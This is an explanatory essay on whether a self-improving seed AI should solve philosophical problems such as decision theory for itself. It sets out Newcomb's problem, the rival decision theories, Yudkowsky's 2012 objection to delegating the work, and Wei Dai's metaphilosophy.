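# Should a self-improving AI be asked to solve philosophical problems such as decision theory for itself?

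## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

A seed AI is a hypothetical first AI built to improve its own design repeatedly until it is far more capable than people. Some early AI safety researchers expected very powerful AI to arrive this way. That AI would act on some answer to several old philosophical questions, such as what is worth wanting and how a rational agent chooses. The researchers therefore had to ask whether people should find the answers first and build them in, or build a seed AI that works them out for itself. Much of the argument has concerned decision theory, an account of which option an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences.

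In *Eli's shortform feed*, on the discussion site LessWrong, Eli Tyre asked why the Singularity Institute, a research group that planned around a seed AI, had wanted to get decision theory right beforehand. Tyre works for Palisade Research, an AI risk organisation, and has done contract work for the institute under its later name. The institute expected many or perhaps all of a seed AI's parts to be flawed at the start. The AI would examine how well each part worked and replace it with a better one. Decision theory looks like one more such part. If the institute's researchers could see that a certain way of making decisions leaves an agent open to exploitation, then an AI on its way to superintelligence (far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) could presumably see it too, and fix it.

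### What the institute planned

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), grew up around the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his 2001 monograph *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky described the design features a benevolent AI would need and called such a system "Friendly". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains the term as an AI that would use its vast intelligence to improve human welfare, instead of maximising something arbitrary such as the number of paperclips in existence. A seed AI's goals must also survive its rewriting of itself, so a Friendly AI is a superintelligence whose goals are good for people and stay good as it changes.

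In *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field*, the independent researcher Wei Dai describes the group's original plan as a race to build a Friendly AI before someone else builds an unfriendly one. Yudkowsky still expressed a similar view in October 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI on its own, and gave the institute's mission as "just go do it". The strategy was to gather people who could map the theoretical problems in the way, and to find the money to pay them.

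Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute around 2012, had already made a rough map of this kind. His *So You Want to Save the World* lists open problems and sorts them into safe architectures, safe goals and strategy. It was public by 5 January 2012, when the blog post *On AI, Singularity et al* (2012) reprinted part of it. Muehlhauser raises a more general form of Tyre's question twice. Early on he asks which problems biological humans will need to solve and which a successful Friendly AI could solve on its own, perhaps with the help of uploads (human minds running as software). Near the end he asks whether people can get an AI to "do Friendly AI philosophy before it takes over the world".

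He answers neither question. On ethics he briefly leans towards handing the work over, suggesting that perhaps the only way to solve the problem is to have an AI do moral philosophy and come to the correct answer. He adds that the exercise might end in the conclusion that human moral concepts are incoherent. He also allows that nobody may settle questions of value in time, in which case the AI would need a theory of how to act while unsure which moral view is right. So the head of the institute treated the division of labour as an open problem at a time when Yudkowsky held a firm view on it.

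### What makes a question philosophical

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them, or when they have no other established method for answering it. In this report, an open philosophical problem is a question with no agreed method for finding or confirming an answer. Factoring a very large number, by contrast, may be beyond any current computer, but people know what would count as an answer, and anyone can check one by multiplying.

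Free will fits the description. Two people can agree on every fact about the brain of someone who orders coffee and still disagree about whether that person could have ordered tea. Consciousness also fits. In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, Dai gives the example of how to tell whether a physical system is having a positive or a negative experience. Decision theory is a less obvious example because it is full of arithmetic, but the arithmetic is rarely in dispute. Philosophers can all work out what each theory implies about the puzzles below, but they disagree about which implication is correct.

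Dai contrasts this with mathematics, where a proof settles a debate. He suggests that philosophy may have no fixed number of rounds of argument and counterargument after which every problem is settled. Muehlhauser is somewhat more hopeful. He says that stating a problem precisely is part of the problem, and that people have sometimes managed it: Claude Shannon turned the vague notion of information into a mathematical quantity, and Andrey Kolmogorov did the same for complexity. A question can therefore stop being philosophical in this sense. Muehlhauser could not say which of the questions on his list needed only such an insight and which were too confused for anyone ever to state precisely.

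One commenter on Dai's essay objected to the working definition, saying that philosophy is good at posing questions and at cutting off pieces for a science to work on, but bad at answering anything. Another replied that physics is largely philosophy of the material world, which would mean philosophy has provided some answers. The two may have been disagreeing about what to call philosophy. Either way, someone has to turn the confused question into a tractable one, and that is the job people might hand to an AI.

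### Newcomb's problem

The standard puzzle in decision theory is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Beforehand, a very reliable predictor forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. The contents are now fixed.

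| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Longterm Wiki calls CDT the dominant theory among working decision theorists. A CDT agent reasons that its choice cannot change what is already in the boxes. Let p be the probability that the million is already there. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both. If the predictor is good, the agent nearly always gets $1,000.

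An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT), CDT's traditional rival, chooses the act with the best expected outcome conditional on its having chosen that act. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Given that the agent takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Given that it takes both, the million is there with probability 0.01, so the expected payoff is $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes one box, and with these payoffs it would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

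Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. To forecast the choice well, the predictor had to work out, in some form, what the agent's procedure would output. An LDT agent therefore treats the forecast and its act as depending on the same computation. If that computation outputs "one box", then very probably the forecast was also "one box" and the million is there. So the LDT agent takes one box, with the same expected $990,000 as the EDT agent, but for a different reason.

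Critics of CDT object that its agents end up poor. Defenders reply that the predictor rewards people for being a certain kind of chooser, and has already paid or withheld that reward by the time they choose, so leaving the $1,000 behind gains them nothing. The critics answer that something is wrong with a theory of rational choice whose followers predictably lose $999,000. The two sides disagree even though each understands the other's calculation, which makes this an open philosophical problem in the sense above.

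### Playing against a copy

Software makes something close to Newcomb's predictor ordinary, because anyone can copy a program. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. The two players could be exact copies of one deterministic program, with the same inputs.

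A CDT agent reasons that its choice has no causal effect on the copy in the other room. Defecting earns it $5 instead of $3 if the copy cooperates, and $1 instead of $0 if the copy defects, so it defects. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets $1. An EDT agent treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of what the copy will choose. It therefore expects $3 from cooperating and $1 from defecting, and cooperates. An LDT agent also cooperates, because it regards itself as choosing the output of the program that both players run.

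So far EDT and LDT agree. They come apart in what Muehlhauser's list calls Solomon's problem, after a paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He has learned that uncharismatic kings tend both to do unjust things of this sort and to lose their thrones to revolts. Lack of charisma, fixed since childhood, causes both; the unjust act itself causes no revolt. An EDT agent in Solomon's place abstains, since sending for her would be bad news about his charisma. A CDT agent with Solomon's desires sends for her, because abstaining cannot make him any more secure. An LDT agent does the same: the rebels are not running or predicting his decision procedure, so its output has no bearing on them. (Some defenders of EDT reply that a king who already knows his own inclinations learns nothing further from his act, so that EDT would let him send for her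 after all.)

Muehlhauser takes Newcomb's problem and Solomon's problem together to suggest that neither CDT nor EDT is ideal. The LDT family is an unfinished attempt to do better. Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, and Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory in 2010. The two theories disagree about a case called counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin that lands tails. The predictor asks for $100 and explains that, on heads, it would have paid $10,000 to anyone it expected to pay on tails. Before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth $4,950 on average. A timeless agent refuses once it has seen tails, while an updateless agent pays because it would have wanted to commit to paying in advance. According to the Longterm Wiki, updateless and functional decision theory superseded timeless decision theory because of this failure. Academic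 philosophers have been unenthusiastic about the LDT family. One who refereed a paper on functional decision theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why the theory has trouble gaining acceptance in his field and, separately, why he thinks it is wrong.

Muehlhauser's list has two entries here. The first is a timeless decision theory "with the bugs worked out", and the bug he names is the 5-and-10 problem. A program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it decides by proving statements of the form "if I take this bill, I get this much money". It will take only one of the bills, and under the ordinary rules of logic, any statement about what follows if it takes the other is true, however absurd. The program can therefore prove that taking the $10 bill would get it nothing, and take the $5 bill because of that proof, which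 makes the proved statement true.

His other entry concerns an agent that is considering rewriting its own decision mechanism and wants assurance that the change will not leave it worse off. Muehlhauser cites Yudkowsky's argument that existing theories have trouble here because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic which implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent that acts only on proofs would then struggle to approve a successor that reasons just as it does. This bears directly on Tyre's question, because Tyre expected this kind of self-repair to take care of decision theory.

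### What a mistake could cost, and who thinks what

If others know that an agent gives in to threats, they have a reason to threaten it. An agent that defects against its own copies needlessly misses the gains from cooperating. Commitments are a subtler danger. According to *The Commitment Races problem*, an agent that simply picks the available option with the best consequences will yield to any commitments it already knows others have made, so every agent has a reason to commit early, before it has thought enough to commit wisely.

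Nobody in this debate thinks such mistakes would always be harmless, but people disagree about who should prevent them. In 2012 Yudkowsky objected to having an AI answer a philosophical question its builders cannot solve, because they could not know their program would output the right answer. Dai holds that a seed AI should ideally solve decision theory for itself by doing philosophy well, but considers bad philosophy by the AI a serious risk. A middle course is to have the AI draw on human philosophical judgement without anyone first understanding how that judgement works. Others would postpone the problem by building only limited systems at first, and some expect an AI with good goals to do well enough even if it starts from CDT. Another dispute is over how far an AI would correct its own decision theory. A CDT agent free to rewrite itself would change, but according to Yudkowsky it would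 not become an LDT agent.

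## Yudkowsky's objection, premise by premise

Yudkowsky stated his objection in a 2012 LessWrong comment on Mitchell Porter's *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology* (2012), a post that reconstructed and criticised the Singularity Institute's plan for a Friendly AI. The institute was about to publish a series on open problems in Friendly AI. Porter thought people would find the framework harder to question after that, so he set out his alternative first.

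### What Porter proposed

According to Porter, a Friendly AI has to model the world correctly, value it correctly and outsmart its opponents. He thought the institute planned to get the values from people. Its researchers would work out the algorithm people use to make choices, then improve it by the algorithm's own standards, since people also use it to criticize themselves.

Porter's main complaint was about consciousness. The institute's AI would form beliefs by finding the simplest system of states and transitions that could have produced its data, a method Porter called computational epistemology. An AI using this method can work out that Z probably caused Y and that Y probably caused X, but Porter thought it could never learn what any of those states is like for whoever is in it. It might have a complete causal model of a person in pain and still not know that one of the states was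 pain, unless somebody told it. He wanted researchers to start from experience as it appears, using the methods of transcendental phenomenology, a philosophical school that goes back to Edmund Husserl, and to look for a physics whose basic objects have the same structure as conscious states. His own guess involved entangled electrons in the brain.

His second complaint was that the institute put too much emphasis on handing its hard problems to uploaded researchers, or to an early AI that simulates researchers. As he described the idea, "you just simulate some humans until they agree that they have solved the problem". Muehlhauser had raised a similar possibility in *So You Want to Save the World*. Porter found the plan somewhat impractical. He also worried that designers with false beliefs about the mind would build those beliefs into the AI as fixed assumptions. False beliefs about physics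 worried him less, because the AI could test rival physical theories against its data.

Yudkowsky replied directly to Porter's post, praising its summary of the plan as accurate and concise. He rejected the complaint about consciousness, comparing it to the claim that our knowledge of circuit design is incomplete because it cannot account for Java classes, which are programming structures. But he did not defend the outsourcing. He wrote that he had been "publicly and repeatedly skeptical" of any proposal to have an AI compute the answer to a philosophical question that its builders cannot solve. He also expected the hardest part of Friendly AI to be winning the race with a design in which every algorithm allows clean self-modification.

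Porter and Yudkowsky distrusted the same plan for different reasons. Porter thought that an AI of this kind could never reach the truth about consciousness by its own methods, while Yudkowsky granted that the plan was possible in principle. Another commenter suggested to Porter that an AI could search through possible accounts of what exists, at random if necessary, and reach any account a human mind can. Porter replied that builders could give an AI the right account as an axiom, and that it might then reason about kinds of pain no human has felt, but that it could not reason from physical causes to pain unaided. Yudkowsky's objection holds whichever of them is right. A random search may well reach the correct account, but the AI still needs some way to recognise it.

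### The argument

Yudkowsky's paragraph is short, and one of its premises is implicit. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. An open philosophical problem is open because nobody knows what procedure would output the right answer. A shortage of computing power is not the obstacle.
2. To be confident that a particular program will output the right answer, its builders have to know why it would.
3. Builders who knew that could probably find the answer themselves with relatively little computing.
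4. So if builders claim to have such a program and also have no idea how to solve the problem, they are probably wrong about the program, and nobody should rely on it.

The second premise, that confidence requires knowing why the program works, is the implicit one. Without it the conclusion doesn't follow, because builders might have another reason to trust their program.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is about what builders can know. People with no idea how to think about free will could write a program that prints the truth about it by luck, but he disputes any claim to know that it will. He called such a claim "quite improbable and definitely very unreliable", which leaves room for exceptions, and he also qualified his remark about computing power with "probably".

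Yudkowsky's example is a program that needs a thousand CPU-years (the work of a thousand processors running for a year) to solve the problem of free will. If the task were to factor a large number, the processors would spend that time trying possible factors. It is much harder to say what they would do to solve free will. They might generate millions of essays on the subject, but the program would then need a test to pick out the correct one. Anyone who could write that test would already know what makes an account of free will correct, and so would have resolved the confusing part of the problem.

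The claim that philosophy lacks procedures is fairly widely shared. Dai's description of philosophy in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* is close to it. A commenter on Dai's later post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) made a slightly different claim, that philosophy consists of all the domains where people have no consensus on clear criteria of success. Lacking a method and lacking a criterion are separate problems, and in philosophy people often have both. A beginner at chess has only the first, because they know what checkmate is but have no good method for winning.

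Still, more thinking might help more than Yudkowsky allows. The same commenter's informal standard is that an answer is good when it seems intuitive, consistent and parsimonious after sufficient reflection, which includes working through special cases and connecting the answer to empirical data. If that is roughly right, some problems may remain open partly because nobody has reflected on them enough, and a machine that reflected for the equivalent of a thousand years could make progress that nobody makes in a forty-year career. Yudkowsky could answer that nobody knows how to program a machine to judge what seems intuitive. A builder would have to copy that judgment from human minds, trusting them without knowing why they get philosophy right.

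### Executable philosophy

Yudkowsky's remark about "relatively little computing power" makes more sense alongside his view of what a solved philosophical problem looks like. He contributed much of the AI alignment material on Arbital, a reference site. Its entry *Executable philosophy* uses that phrase for philosophy meant to help people design AI. Such philosophy has to use terms that people can use in writing programs, and it has to produce answers within years or decades.

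Free will is the standard example. The method replaces "Is free will compatible with determinism?" with "What algorithm in the brain feels from the inside like free will?" The original question may have no answer, because "free will" may not stand for anything coherent, but something in people's heads is producing the puzzlement, so the new question must have one. Saying that humans evolved to feel free because the feeling was socially useful leaves the feeling itself unexplained. The work is finished when the question no longer feels confusing, not when a position sounds persuasive. A test is whether one could now write an AI that would be confused in the same way.

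On this view, most of the work of solving a philosophical problem is getting it to the point where someone could program it. Anyone who can specify a program that settles the question of free will has already done the philosophy, and running the program adds little. This is presumably why the thousand CPU-years struck Yudkowsky as absurd.

But the argument is then open to the same doubts as the method. The method assumes that human thought is computable and that everything reduces to physics, which Porter disputed, at least for current physics. It also suits some questions better than others. A reader of the Arbital entry asked how one would translate "Are there unverifiable truths?", or the question of when one thing is part of another, into a question about designing an AI. It is less obvious that solutions to such questions would be short specifications that anyone could run.

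### A chess program that beats its authors

In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a six-game match. None of its builders could have beaten him or found the program's best moves unaided, yet they seem to have had good reason to trust it.

They knew the goal exactly, since the rules of chess define checkmate, and they knew the method. A conventional chess program lists the legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It scores the positions at the end of each line and picks the move whose worst outcome is best. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking two moves ahead for each side means examining 35⁴ positions, or about 1.5 million. A person could do each step with a pencil, but there are too many steps. Searching every line to the end of the game would give perfect play, but Claude Shannon estimated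 that there are around 10¹²⁰ possible games, which is too many to search. Chess is therefore well specified but too computationally intensive for a human mind, and Yudkowsky said that philosophical problems are not like that.

Deep Blue does show that knowing a procedure doesn't always make the answer easy to compute. Yudkowsky could reply that chess once had a philosophical part too, and that this part took little computation. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. Arbital describes a scenario in which modern philosophers take up the problem at that stage and write papers on whether the "goodness" of a move is a primitive property. A programmer would see that explaining good moves in terms of "better" moves doesn't help anyone write a program. An explanation that does help, a search with scored positions, takes a paragraph to state. People could see that it made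 sense without running anything, and needed heavy computing only to apply it.

This is a good reply, but it narrows the objection, because other philosophical questions could divide in the same way. If people worked out what makes an action right, in terms a programmer could use, finding out which actions are right in complicated circumstances might still take enormous amounts of computing. The 2012 argument would not count against giving that job to a machine. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, divides the work in roughly this way.

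Programs that teach themselves challenge more strongly the idea that builders need to know why their program works. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. In a 100-game match with Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, it won 28 games and drew the rest. Its builders had not specified what makes a position good, and they could not have extracted a full account of it from the trained network. They knew the goal, the general learning method and, after a while, the program's track record. Yudkowsky's best answer is that the rules of chess determined the score of every practice game, so the builders knew why training would tend towards winning play, even though they couldn't explain particular moves.

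A commenter under Porter's post raised a similar case, though not as an objection to Yudkowsky. In a discussion of how an AI would tell which beings are conscious, the commenter compared the task to recognising a teacup. People don't know how they do it, and introspection has done little for machine vision. Programs have since become very good at recognising teacups by learning from large numbers of pictures that people have labelled, without anyone first discovering the human procedure. But people could give the right answer for nearly every picture, and they can't do that for whether an octopus or a computer program is in pain. Another commenter, on Dai's 2023 post, made the general point that people do best and go astray least where reality gives them quick feedback. Most of philosophy lacks the quick feedback available in chess and teacup recognition.

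### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The question had been open since 1852. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then checked each arrangement and found that replacing it with something smaller would leave a map that still needed five colours. So there is no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no such map at all. The checking took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

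Appel and Haken knew the goal and the method. They didn't know the result beforehand, since one of the arrangements might have failed the check, and they would then have had to look for a different list. They could also say exactly why a successful run would settle the question, which is the understanding Yudkowsky asks of builders. But they needed a lot of computing to find the answer. If his remark about computing power applied to every kind of problem, this case would refute it.

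It doesn't apply to every kind of problem, and Yudkowsky could point out that the four-colour theorem was never a philosophical problem, since everyone agreed that a map needing five colours would refute it. The open question is whether philosophical problems also take a lot of computation once somebody has made them precise. Two of Muehlhauser's examples of concepts that people have made precise suggest different answers. Shannon's measure of information is a one-line formula, and anyone can use it to work out by hand that a fair coin toss carries one bit. That fits Yudkowsky's expectation well. Kolmogorov's measure of complexity is just as short and easy to understand. The complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Yet mathematicians have proved that no program can compute this for every string.

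Some problems in decision theory might need a lot of computation, and others might not. A long calculation seems unlikely to settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem. But the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for an agent trying to approve its own successor is already partly mathematical, and solving it might require a proof as long as Appel and Haken's. The remark about computing power is therefore best read as a guess about what philosophical solutions tend to be like, which is reasonable for free will but less so for the technical parts of decision theory.

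### The hired expert

Most people who pay a structural engineer to design a footbridge understand the goal, which is that the bridge should stand, but cannot follow the calculations. They rely on the engineer's track record and on institutions, such as licensing boards, that keep track records for them. If confidence always required understanding why a method works, nearly everyone would be wrong to walk across a bridge.

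The premise about confidence is therefore too strong. The natural fix is to require only that builders have some good reason to expect the right answer, which a track record can provide. Yudkowsky could accept this and keep most of his objection, because a track record exists only where somebody could check the earlier answers. A badly designed bridge falls down, but no comparable event reveals that a philosopher is wrong about Newcomb's problem.

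People could build up a track record for an AI by testing it on problems that used to be philosophical. For example, they could ask an AI that had never seen Shannon's work to make the notion of information precise, then see whether its answer was as good as his. A run of successes would be real evidence, but from a biased sample, because the problems people have already settled are the ones that turned out to have crisp answers. Consciousness may not be like that.

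Porter's simulated researchers are hired experts whose work is especially hard to check, because the only sign that they have finished is that they agree. Dai gave a reason to distrust that sign when he wrote, in the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, that humans "do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognize good philosophy". His evidence was the popularity of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem among professional philosophers, though a philosopher who takes both boxes would draw the opposite lesson about who is bad at philosophy. Another participant suggested that philosophy is a social process, so anyone who understood the world would understand how philosophy proceeds. Dai replied that he mainly wanted to know how philosophical reasoning should ideally work. A perfect simulation of a philosophy department would instead reproduce how its members actually reason,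 including their mistakes.

However, the same doubt applies to living researchers. If the Singularity Institute's staff had worked on decision theory for ten years and come to agree, they would also have been trusting brains whose reliability on such questions nobody can explain. Anyone who trusts the humans therefore needs a reason not to trust the simulation. Supporters of the outsourcing plan, as Porter describes it, reasoned similarly that a good enough simulation would be just as good as ordinary humans.

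Yudkowsky would probably answer that people who solve a problem themselves can see why the solution works, while people who are given the AI's output can't. This difference is large if the output is only a verdict, such as "take one box". It is smaller if the AI also gives reasons that people can follow, although they may not be able to tell good reasons from merely persuasive ones. It is larger again if a superintelligence would use philosophical methods that no person has thought of, as defenders of delegation expect.

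### A margin of understanding

In 2018 Yudkowsky asked for more than he had in 2012. Michael Cohen had started a Facebook discussion by doubting that a superintelligence with good goals would need anything better than CDT. Yudkowsky thought that a limited first AI might get by with CDT, but that its builders should understand LDT anyway. His general reason was that people who write the most sophisticated program they can are not clever enough to debug it, so builders should understand the theory of a program one step more sophisticated than the one they build.

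Yudkowsky illustrated this with two methods of sorting a list, mergesort and quicksort. He said he would much more readily trust a programmer who understood quicksort but chose mergesort because it was easier to debug than one who chose mergesort because it was the best method they thought they could grasp. The first programmer knows what they are giving up. Similarly, builders who understood LDT would know which thoughts and powers they had to keep away from a CDT agent.

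By this standard, people with no theory of philosophical reasoning should not build an AI to do philosophy for them. But builders can meet the standard without knowing the answers in advance. A programmer can understand quicksort perfectly without being able to recite a million names in alphabetical order. In the same way, people with a good general theory of philosophical reasoning could have a margin of understanding and still not know what to say about free will. They would know why their program should get the right answer without knowing the answer themselves, a combination Yudkowsky thought improbable in 2012. So a lot depends on whether such a theory is possible.

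### Whether one procedure could solve every problem

Dai had raised almost that question in the 2012 thread. Replying to Yudkowsky, he asked how likely it was that a single procedure could solve all philosophical problems, so that, for example, the brain would solve consciousness in essentially the same way it works on decision theory. He meant a procedure people could isolate, so the human mind as a whole did not count.

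Yudkowsky answered, "Very low, of course," but added that, from a nonscientist's point of view, a single procedure did turn out to solve all empirical problems. He also said that problems generally look much more complicated than their solutions, so our many current confusions don't suggest that equally many truths lie behind the answers.

The comparison with science is awkward for his objection. Somebody who understands randomised trials knows why they work: assigning patients by chance makes the two groups alike on average, so a large enough difference in outcomes is probably due to the drug. This gives them reason to trust a trial's result before anyone knows it, even though getting it may take years and thousands of patients. If philosophy had a method like that, builders could reasonably give it to an AI and wait. The objection is strongest if every philosophical problem needs its own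 special insight, and Yudkowsky's "very low" suggests that he thought something close to this. He gave no argument for the estimate, and a person in 1500 might have put equally low odds on one method some day explaining disease, tides and combustion.

Porter nominated transcendental phenomenology, which he called a strong candidate for philosophy's final answer and likened to string theory in physics. He admitted that he had not reproduced or verified all of its claims. A candidate procedure helps little unless someone can explain why its results would be right, and Porter, the main advocate of phenomenology in the thread, could not yet do that.

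Dai drew a different conclusion from the low odds. If no single procedure exists, he could not see how people would solve all the philosophical problems that a Friendly AI requires before somebody built another kind of general AI. In his view, progress was slow, each step forward mostly revealed further problems, and nobody had a good way to verify that a step was forward. He asked Yudkowsky whether it was reasonable to project future confusion from the current amount and the rates at which people clear up old confusions and run into new ones. If new ones arrive faster than people clear up old ones, the total grows however hard people work. He also asked how much of Yudkowsky's relative optimism came from his work on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, since the two already disagreed about how much that work had achieved.

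## The case for letting the AI do the philosophy

Dai has low hopes for human progress on these problems, but an AI might get just as stuck. The case for giving it the work therefore depends on what a superintelligence would do when it met a problem it had no method for, which Yudkowsky's example of the thousand CPU-years doesn't cover.

### Looking for a method

The program in that example follows one procedure from beginning to end, and extra computing only lets it run for longer. People doing philosophy try one way of thinking about a problem, notice that it leads nowhere, and look for another. Occasionally they find one so good that the problem stops being philosophy. Thane Ruthenis's prize-winning essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* gives the examples of physics, which grew out of natural philosophy, economics, out of moral philosophy, and psychology, out of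 the philosophy of mind. People started without the methods of these fields and had to discover them.

A superintelligence could presumably find procedures for solving problems as people do, and do it better. It would need more of the general ability people use to find them, not a ready-made procedure for free will. That ability arose in humans without a designer who understood it. On this view, Yudkowsky is right that nobody knows which procedure would output the right answer, but that is true at the start of any hard problem.

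A second argument for delegation is that nobody can list all the questions in advance. In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), Dai wrote that builders who wanted to solve every philosophical problem first and code the solutions into the AI would have to anticipate every problem it might meet "from now until the end of the universe". He could name some, such as how an agent should reason if others can copy it, and what should happen to an AI's goals when its picture of the world changes radically, but he saw no way to be sure that his list was complete. For example, an AI told to protect people might learn that physics has no sharp boundary between a person and the surrounding air, and would then have to decide what its goal refers to. Even if builders met Yudkowsky's demand on free will, consciousness and decision theory, their AI could still face a question they had never considered,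 and it would then be doing philosophy whether or not they had planned for it. This argument is stronger than the one about methods, because it holds however good people are at philosophy.

### How would the AI recognise a good method?

An AI searching through methods needs a test for judging them, just as it would if it were searching through essays on free will, and its builders have to write or train that test. The AI could find better tests for itself, but it would need a standard for judging those too. At some level it relies on a standard it did not choose, and all its other conclusions depend on it.

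The same regress comes up in more practical proposals. Matthew Adelstein, a blogger and former visiting scholar at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, argued on its podcast that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. He thinks that locking in current human values would be a catastrophe, and that the alternative is to build AIs that people trust to do reflective moral philosophy. He and the host, Fin Moorhouse, discussed having AIs design the tests used to develop better AIs, or training several AIs with different rules for forming beliefs to see whether they converge. Moorhouse doubted that this kind of recursive self-evaluation works well enough.

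His doubt seems right where AIs write the tests. If the first AI rates eloquent arguments slightly above sound ones, its tests will reward eloquence, and its successor may favor eloquence even more. Looking for convergence is more promising, because agreement between AIs with different rules would be surprising if the rules were arbitrary. But AIs that all learned from the same human writing could agree because they share a mistake.

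The regress doesn't rule out progress. Every human thinker also starts with standards they never chose, and people still developed physics, though they had experimental feedback, which philosophy mostly lacks.

The reply from method-finding partly succeeds, because builders don't have to know a separate procedure for each philosophical problem. But they still need some reason to think that the AI's way of searching leads towards right answers. That is one thing to understand instead of hundreds, provided that philosophical problems share a method, which Yudkowsky doubted.

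### Philosophy as slow, general problem solving

Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (February 2019) suggests that philosophy may be a fully general way of solving problems, or at least that people seem to have no reason to think it isn't. It is also very slow. A person working alone for a lifetime has little chance of becoming justifiably confident about many philosophical problems, and humanity has been working on some of them for thousands of years.

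Dai's evidence for a general ability is how people respond to unfamiliar cases. According to Dai, a machine learning system extrapolates in an essentially random way when its inputs are unlike its training data. But people sometimes notice that a case is new and feel confused. For example, many people hesitate when asked whether insects or programs that learn from rewards deserve moral concern, instead of applying the rule they use for dogs. They can then think about how the rule should extend.

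A commenter thought ordinary probability theory could explain this. An agent that has seen a coin land heads 1,000 times in a row is very sure of the coin's bias. One tail makes it less sure, and it feels confused and explores more. If the agent began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, the standard deviation of its beliefs does grow by about 40% on that toss. But this agent started with a complete list of hypotheses, which were all the possible biases of a coin. Nobody has such a list for the moral standing of insects, and much of the philosophical work is finding out what could go on it.

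Dai argues that if philosophy is general but slow, people should use it to find faster methods for whole classes of problems. He thinks they have historically done this by working out the philosophy of science, logic and decision theory, rather than using philosophy to settle individual scientific questions, theorems and decisions. The next step would be to work out how philosophy itself succeeds. Dai's own interests moved in the same direction, as he recounts in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. He took up probability theory at about 20, moved to decision theory at 25 because probability seemed to come from it, and moved to metaphilosophy at 35 because decision theory seemed to come from people doing philosophy. Ten years later he reported that he was not making much progress on it by himself.

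Dai applies the same reasoning to how an AI should use its computing power. In a 2019 comment that he quoted again in Tyre's thread, he wrote that it seems bad, and potentially dangerous, to put a superhuman amount of computation into anything except philosophy. Any decision theory that people come up with might have a flaw that other agents could exploit or that makes the AI bad at negotiating. An AI that puts its computing power into carrying out the theory will also act on the flaw. Dai would rather have the AI look for such flaws until it concludes, through its own philosophical reasoning, that it should do something else.

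Dai therefore answered Tyre that a seed AI should ideally solve decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy. He distinguished this from an AI that reasons through its current decision theory, which approves a change only if that theory recommends it. An AI doing philosophy could ask whether the theory is any good. Dai's advice is hard to follow literally, though, because an AI has to keep itself running and secure while it thinks, and it needs some way to decide how to do that.

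Dai's account also conflicts with Yudkowsky's remark that a known procedure would need relatively little computing. If philosophy can solve every problem in some very large class, then using it must sometimes take as much computation as the hardest problem in the class requires. Ruthenis makes the related point that a single competent engineer can apply an existing set of concepts, but finding a useful new set usually takes an entire field. Neither point shows that solving free will needs a thousand CPU-years, since a general method could take much longer on the hardest problems than on that one. But they make it plausible that people could understand the method and still not know the answers.

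### Why Dai doubts that an AI could learn it from examples

People can train a machine to imitate a skill that nobody understands, so an obvious shortcut is to train an AI on what philosophers say and write. Dai explains his doubts about this by comparing philosophy to a general Turing machine, a concept from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine prints its answer and stops, but a general one can edit what it has printed, and it solves a problem if it eventually stops editing and leaves the right answer. An observer can never be sure that it has made its last edit. Dai thinks that people who depended on such a machine should try to reverse-engineer it and, if they couldn't, protect it carefully. They might also try to train a model on the machine's observable behaviour, as the shortcut would do with philosophers.

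To show why this is hard, he divides philosophical reasoning into three activities:

- proposing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments
- evaluating the ones that people have already proposed
- updating a hidden state, in response to past arguments, that changes how one proposes and evaluates later ones

A philosopher might at first think it obvious that she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Then she hears about the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of herself, and starts to distrust any argument that begins "my choice can't affect that". Ten years later, that distrust leads her to write a paper about voting. An AI can learn from the paper, but she may never have written down the change in her thinking that led to it.

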